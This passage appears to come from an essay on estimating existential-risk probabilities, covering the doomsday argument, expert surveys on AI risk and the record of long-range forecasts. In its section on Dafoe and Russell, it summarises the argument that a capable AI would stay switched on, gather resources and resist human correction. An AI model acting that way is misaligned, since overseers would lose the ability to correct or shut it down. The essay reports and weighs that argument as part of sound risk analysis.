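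Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit this depends much more on speculation. Their main example is the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, Kennedy's odds were one man's judgement, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less well supported than the figure for natural risk.

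### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument needs no fossils at all. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. Bostrom explains it with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. You don't know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the urn on the left, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten if the urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one. If you began with even odds, the probability that you have the small urn is now:

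(½ × 1/10) ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

The argument then replaces the balls with people. Bostrom estimates that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in total, because we die out soon, or 200 trillion, because we spread through the galaxy. If you were equally likely to be any of them, your actual place is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion.

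Suppose that, after thinking about wars, diseases and so on, you had given early extinction a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. Your birth rank multiplies those odds by 1,000, which makes them 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. A starting figure of 5% rises to 98%, and even 0.1% rises to 50%.

The crucial step is what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever observes anything. His *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* defends it with a thought experiment in which a hundred people are in separate cubicles, 90 of them blue on the outside and ten red. Nobody can see the colour of their own cubicle. If everyone bets on blue, 90% of them win, so it seems right for each person to be 90% confident of being in a blue one. The question is whether the two situations are similar enough for the same reasoning to apply to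 a person's place in history.

The 91% figure depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that there are many more than two possible totals. He considers someone who at first thinks every total up to 10¹⁰⁰ people equally likely. Learning their birth rank shifts this person towards smaller totals, as the argument requires, but still leaves only about a 4% chance that the total is below 200 trillion. People can therefore use the doomsday argument to decide which way to revise an estimate they already have, but not to arrive at that estimate in the first place.

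A simpler version, by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, tries to do without one. Gott assumes that we are observing humanity at a random moment in its existence, so there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of its lifespan. Since the species has lasted about 200,000 years, this gives a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more. Bostrom rejects this argument in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, because it ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist with a truck full of explosives shouldn't use the age of Stonehenge to predict that it will stand for another century.

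### Objections to the doomsday argument

Elliott Sober's *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* treats the sampling assumptions as testable factual claims. In 1969 Gott used his method to predict how long the Soviet Union, then about 50 years old, would last, and the prediction came true. But the method also implies that one in 40 such regimes will last another 1,950 years, which Sober doubts. The method did better with Broadway shows. Of the 44 running when Gott published in 1993, 38 had closed by 2002, and their closing dates were spread roughly as he would have expected.

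Sober argues against Leslie that an urn is a good model only when some real process picks things at random, and nothing picked his birth date. He also derives a test from Leslie's assumption. If it held generally, the organisations a person joins early in life should tend to close before equally old ones the person joins later, and Sober sees no sign that they do. Leslie's defenders can answer that they are describing what to believe when you don't know your place, which doesn't require a physical lottery. This reply is fair for the cubicles but less convincing for birth ranks, because nobody ever knows all about human history except where they come in it.

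Another difficulty is the reference class, the set of observers from which you imagine yourself drawn. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find you are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong in the reference class, you should be about 99% sure the coin landed heads. If they don't, the probability of heads is still 50%. Olum finds it absurd that the answer should depend on how intelligent chimpanzees are when you already know you are human.

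Leslie thought that people could choose the class to suit their question, just as someone counting the red balls in an urn can decide which shades to call red. But machines or greatly altered descendants might succeed us, and if they don't count as members of the class, the argument could be right about "doom" even though civilisation continues. Leslie expected such a succession to take centuries, but many people now working on AI expect it much sooner.

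Olum's own solution is the self-indication assumption. Under this rule, your existence is evidence that many people exist, since a world with more people has more places for you to occupy. A future with 200 trillion people therefore gets 1,000 times as much weight before you consider your birth rank, and the 1% chance of early extinction falls to about 0.001%. Your birth rank then multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, which brings the chance back to 1%, so the doomsday argument has no effect.

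The rule also has an awkward consequence. Bostrom imagines physicists about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because one theory implies a trillion times as many observers and so must be true. But rejecting the rule has equally strange results. In a case that Olum takes from Bostrom, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and badly damaging the Earth. People resolve to settle space on a huge scale only if it explodes. The doomsday argument's reasoning implies that their plan makes the explosion unlikely, even if the star's fate was decided long ago.

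Philosophers haven't settled whether the doomsday argument works. Bostrom wrote in 1997 that he had once thought it flawed but was no longer sure. In a 2002 chapter he calls it unrefuted but says that it ultimately fails, and in *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle* he describes it as "inconclusive", though "not for any trivial reason". Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, rejects it using a rule about matching one's beliefs to known chances. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* looks for a position between the pessimism of the urn analogy and the optimism of the self-indication assumption. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen proposes a related argument based on how unlikely anyone is to be among the most important people who will ever live.

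Bostrom, Olum, Sober and Thomas all deny that the argument proves its conclusion, but they disagree about where it goes wrong. Until someone settles that, the argument is a poor reason to raise an estimate from 1% to 91%. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI doesn't depend on it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

FHI also studied what to do about such doubts. According to Sandberg, methodology was one of its three main interests in its early years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which a journal published in 2010, begin with a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

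P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical line means "given". The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the second part does the same for an unsound argument. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe would then have a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second part is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report.

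An error rate of one in 1,000 is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Calculations can also rest on wrong physics. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

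The paper on natural extinction, which Ord co-wrote, also contains two small errors. It gives 1 in 200 million as the chance of surviving 200,000 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, but the correct figure is nearly 1 in 500 million. It also treats eruptions every 17,000 years as more frequent than its limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, when they are less frequent. Neither error affects the paper's limits.

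The main test case is particle accelerators. A safety study for one at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance of a disaster involving an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom announced that they had found a mistake. The study had not accounted for the fact that only survivors can observe the past. They corrected it and still found the risk tiny. Thomas now denies that this was a mistake. If Thomas is right, the error was in the correction. Either way, experts had overlooked a problem in an important argument about risk.

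*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano went much further at an FHI conference in 2008, where he spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. But physicists can reduce the danger of error by finding independent arguments, as Mangano and a colleague had done. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes could do harm, those produced by cosmic rays would already have done it. Even if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars would show that such black holes grow too slowly to matter.

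The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the risk of disaster if the argument is unsound. A mistake in a safety study only returns people to what they would have believed without the study, and doesn't make a disaster likely. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the first example is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues conceded that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" of this number, but they still wanted more analysis before anyone relied on the safety report. They answered the complaint that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil much as Hansson did, by saying that nobody knows of a mechanism by which a pencil could destroy the world.

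They also applied the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### Discounting a high estimate

Doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate, but it can also lower a high one. Ord and colleagues accept this for extremely high estimates. They say that a moderate estimate hardly moves, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%, but that is true only if the argument is almost certain to be sound. A long argument about a machine that nobody has built deserves less confidence. If it has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right provided the earlier ones are, the chance that all seven are right is about 21%.

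Suppose, then, that someone argues for a 10% risk of extinction, that the argument has a 20% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 0.1% if it isn't. The total is:

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0208

So the risk is about 2%, a fifth of the original claim. A critic who gives this answer must defend both the 0.1% and the 20%. Showing that one route to disaster is unlikely doesn't rule out others. Someone who would put the risk at 5% even without the argument gets a total of 6%. A flawed argument can also make a risk look too small.

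A 2% risk would still be high enough for Price, who argues that a disaster this bad deserves attention at much lower odds. The discount matters more to a donor choosing between causes, since cutting the estimate fivefold may change which grant looks best. Price accepts that the probabilities in such decisions are often "imprecise, contested", and that people have to get them from experts' qualitative judgements. This applies to the critic's 0.1% as well as the original 10%.

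## Asking experts for probabilities

The survival record covers almost only natural dangers, so researchers who wanted a probability for AI or engineered diseases usually had to ask people for one. FHI did so in July 2008, at its Oxford conference on global catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reported the participants' median guesses about what would happen before 2100. Twelve years later, Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice*. The two sets of estimates differ slightly in scope, because Ord's cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction, over the next 100 years.

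| Danger | Conference median for extinction, 2008 | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent or unaligned AI | 5% | 10% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% | no separate estimate |
| All wars | 4% | no separate estimate |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | about 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| All dangers together | 19% | about 17%, or one in six |

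The two totals are almost the same, but the estimates for individual threats differ. Nanotechnology weapons ranked joint first with AI at the 2008 conference, while Ord did not list them separately. His figure for nuclear war is a tenth of the conference's. The totals may therefore reflect a general sense of danger more than a judgement about each threat.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat their results with caution. They had left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. They also suspected several biases, including people's tendency to think a disaster more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. They didn't report how many people answered, and the respondents had all chosen to attend a four-day conference about catastrophes.

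Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his figure for AI covers a range from about 3% to 30%. That figure makes up more than half of his total. He started from an even chance that people would build general AI this century, so the figure implies roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if they do. His estimates also allow for some effort to reduce the dangers, so they would be higher if the world ignored those dangers.

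### Bostrom's survey and Etzioni's

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked only about AI. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom then told respondents to assume such machines would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst outcome, labelled "existential catastrophe".

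That average depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24%, and those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 18%. The figure was 8% among the 100 most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The first group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, because 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association's members.

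Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest thought. The survey is now mostly of historical interest. When asked which research would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, which today's leading systems use.

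Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's respondents were unrepresentative. In 2016 he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, senior researchers honoured by the field's main American society. He asked when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the headline, the experts didn't think it was a threat to humanity.

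But Etzioni hadn't asked about threats. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later led FHI's work on AI governance, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, pointed this out in the same magazine. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. The two surveys also conflict less than Etzioni suggested. The most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2050, and then an even chance of superintelligence within another 30 years. Someone with those views would also have ticked "more than 25 years".

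Dafoe and Russell's other reply was that Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* didn't rest on surveys. It rests on an argument about what a very capable machine would do, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out roughly as follows:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.
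- Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged.
- A machine that can improve itself might quickly become far more capable than people.
- When people notice that it isn't doing what they meant, they will try to correct it, and it will resist because correction would stop it from reaching its goal.
- By then it will be capable enough to succeed.

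Neither a poll about dates nor a poll of worried experts can settle this argument. It depends on whether people would build a machine that pursues a fixed goal so consistently, and fail to notice the problem until it was too late to correct. Even if every step is plausible, we can't tell from the argument whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 0.1%. Dafoe and Russell were right that Bostrom didn't need surveys to show that superintelligence might be dangerous, but anyone who wants a probability still has to rely on somebody's judgement.

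### Recent surveys

In October 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but some people gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%.

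Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* observed that many headlines reduced this to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace accepts that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

About 15% of the researchers Grace contacted took part, so critics suspected that worried people had been more likely to respond. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median answer among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines was also 5%.

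This last result is good evidence that activists didn't produce the figure, but it also makes the figure less impressive as expert opinion. If researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be a round number for "unlikely but possible" rather than something they learned from their work.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking for probabilities at all. They thought asking such questions treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and conceals how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Of the 3,718 who wrote something, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse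 (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. The figure shows that few researchers rank that risk first, but it doesn't show that they think it negligible. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. Grace's respondents had similar priorities, since 86% of those asked thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

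O'Donovan and colleagues also had a lower response rate than Grace. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts their rate at 4%, which is about the share of people invited whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, from a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if AI by then can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Experts who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be could therefore still give very different overall estimates if they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

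### How wording and respondents change the answer

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, and another the chance that it would do so because people couldn't control it. The median estimate was 5% for any cause and 10% for loss of control, although loss of control can't be more likely than all causes combined. Mentioning it probably helped people imagine how the disaster could happen, the kind of bias Sandberg and Bostrom had suspected in 2008.

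Questions about dates had the same problem. Researchers on average gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The answers also depended on whether the question specified a probability or a date. Researchers who were asked when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability by particular years gave answers that implied 34 years.

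The largest effect appeared in a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, they gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who had answered in the usual way. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff but probably mattered less for experts who already had well-considered views.

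Grace doubts that this explains the 5% from AI researchers, because someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. The point about rounding is fair, but the lightning example may lower answers just as percentages raise them, and nobody knows which format comes closer to what people believe. Grace knows of only one experiment that found this effect.

The choice of respondents can also change the answer, so an organisation could get the number it wanted by choosing whom to invite. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from Grace's, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording and the date also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers deliberately brought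 together 22 people who disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

### Better and worse ways to get a number

In 2020 SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods that researchers had used to put probabilities on existential hazards. They graded each method on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, whether researchers with little money can use it, and how useful its results are to policymakers and the public. They found no method that was best for every purpose. They criticised more sharply how often people who study existential risk go on citing numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

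Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in the same journal, *Futures*. He looked again at the ten methods in the review and found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. Asking a single expert takes a few minutes, while a fault tree, which breaks a disaster into separate failures as Weinberg's reactor engineers did, can take months.

Baum had already helped build a fault tree for an AI catastrophe. Such a model makes disagreements easier to find, since two people can compare their probabilities for each step. But somebody still has to guess the probability of steps that have never happened.

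Baum also examined how the probability of existential catastrophe depends on the severity of the events that might cause it. A war that kills a billion people is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recover, so an analyst has to estimate both the chance of the war and the chance of recovery. In the 2008 survey, the median estimate for nuclear war was 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, both medians were 5%. Participants evidently thought that most people would survive even a terrible nuclear war, but that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, a difference that a single percentage for each danger would not have shown.

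### The argument against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts useful. But they think a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a number nobody can explain isn't a justification.

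Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. One is to use past cases, as car insurers do. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

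Another method is to calculate the risk from an accepted theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have recorded to large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Some forecasters compare computers with the human brain to predict when general AI will arrive, but even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control it.

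That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, however, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in scored tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to such a different kind of event. They also argue that ordinary scoring can't expose people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better.

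Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the small difference in their skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. A tester who asks only about rare events needs far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. Testers can therefore catch people who grossly exaggerate the probability of rare events. But they can't check whether someone who judges rare floods and bankruptcies well is equally good at judging AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about past cases is much stronger than their argument about scoring.

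Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. Policymakers may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

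One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also choose policies that would do good if the risk were high.

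Grace answers, much as Bostrom did in 1997, that governments can't avoid guessing, and that the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Doing nothing also exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to, but that doesn't mean surveys can settle the matter. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. It would not be worth it at the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%, but it would be well worth it at the worried group's 20%. The calculation at least shows that the government needs to find out whether the risk is above 0.2%. If a rule cost only $10 million, the threshold would be 0.0002%, and both groups should support it.

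Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses the example of a die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

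Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know. One expert might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both think the evidence against a catastrophe is three times as strong as the evidence for it, so both could state a probability of 25%. A minister who heard only that figure wouldn't know that the second expert had almost no evidence either way, or that more research might completely change that expert's answer. But the three numbers are still the expert's own judgements, and a change of wording could affect them too.

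## How long-range forecasts have turned out

Experts' probabilities for this century would deserve more trust if people had often forecast distant events well. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) describes his search for evidence on whether they had. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on existential risk, and wanted to know how far it could rely on its own forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few studies in which researchers had scored large collections of old forecasts, but concluded that he could learn little from them.

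Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 somebody predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was precise enough to score, and it was slightly too high, since the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years, and it isn't obvious where a city ends.

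Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. A high success rate means little if the predictions were easy, so researchers need to compare it with that of a simple method, such as assuming that the current trend will continue. Muehlhauser found few such comparisons. In most cases nobody had planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

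### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a more encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare from 1990s works that looked ahead to about 2020, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored how far each forecast had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). A technology counted if anyone in a developed country was selling it, was using it experimentally or had a fully tested prototype. The average score was 0.76.

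Kott and Perconti cite a far lower figure from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 years or more ahead succeeded. But Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the date was roughly right. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would have succeeded only if the technology had arrived between 2014 and 2026, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. People seem to be much better at predicting what engineers will eventually build than when they will build it.

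Kott and Perconti had no simple method to compare their result with, and some of the forecasts were easy. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, although the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with such rotors, had already flown in 1989. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, and they recognise this as a serious limitation. It is more serious for existential risk, because the greatest danger may be one that nobody has listed.

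Accuracy varied widely with the type of technology. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the rest. Albright's explanation was that computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful since before 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to follow.

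### Political forecasts after 25 years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is best known for testing experts' political forecasts, mostly over periods of one to five years. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or the economy ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". But in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

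Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 each gave the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

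| Average score over 25 years | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the base rate | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The forecasters did better than both simple methods on both subjects, even though the base rates came from what had happened by 2022, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did best. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics that changes a border.

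This is real but limited evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so anyone who predicted those three changes and doubted there would be others would have scored very well. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance of succeeding.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but this hardly shows that they were right, since that outcome had an 89% chance by their estimate and an 82% chance by the others'. Someone who had trusted both groups equally in 1997 should now favour the specialists by only about 52 to 48. Tetlock and colleagues point out that if a weapon had been used,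 the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. Years without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence for deciding whether its probability was closer to 1% or 10%.

The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, so people who start with a figure for the next few years and adjust it only slightly may greatly underestimate the risk by 2100. Overestimating the early risk can hide this error because the two mistakes partly cancel.

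### Predictions about AI since 1950

FHI's researchers also examined the record of predictions about AI, one of their own subjects. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of these predictions in 2012. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarised it and added five case studies. Two people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, had collected 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

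The predicted dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging. More than a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts both favoured that interval, and so did people whose predicted date had already passed. If the predictions had followed evidence about the technology, the expected wait should have changed as researchers learned more.

Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive differed from other people's. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation, which measures spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. With dates spread that widely, many of the experts must have been wrong by decades. The similar spread doesn't mean the two groups were equally accurate, because one group's dates could have centered on a much better date. Nobody could tell which group was closer,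 because human-level AI hadn't arrived.

Psychologists have found that people become good at judgements they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on. But someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive usually does so once or twice and waits decades to learn the answer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking such a problem into parts and building a model, because experts are often better at designing models than at making predictions.

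Armstrong and colleagues' case studies show how hard it is to recognise a good forecaster in advance. In 1955 four leading scientists proposed that ten people spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance in that time. The proposal led to the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its time. Ten years later Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that the early optimism would fade because computers couldn't cope with ambiguity and context. He was right for decades, but he also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits.

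In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. By late 2026 AI models used language fluently and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Dartmouth scientists were right about what machines could do, but it took about 70 years longer than they expected. Dreyfus correctly predicted the delay but underestimated what machines could eventually do.

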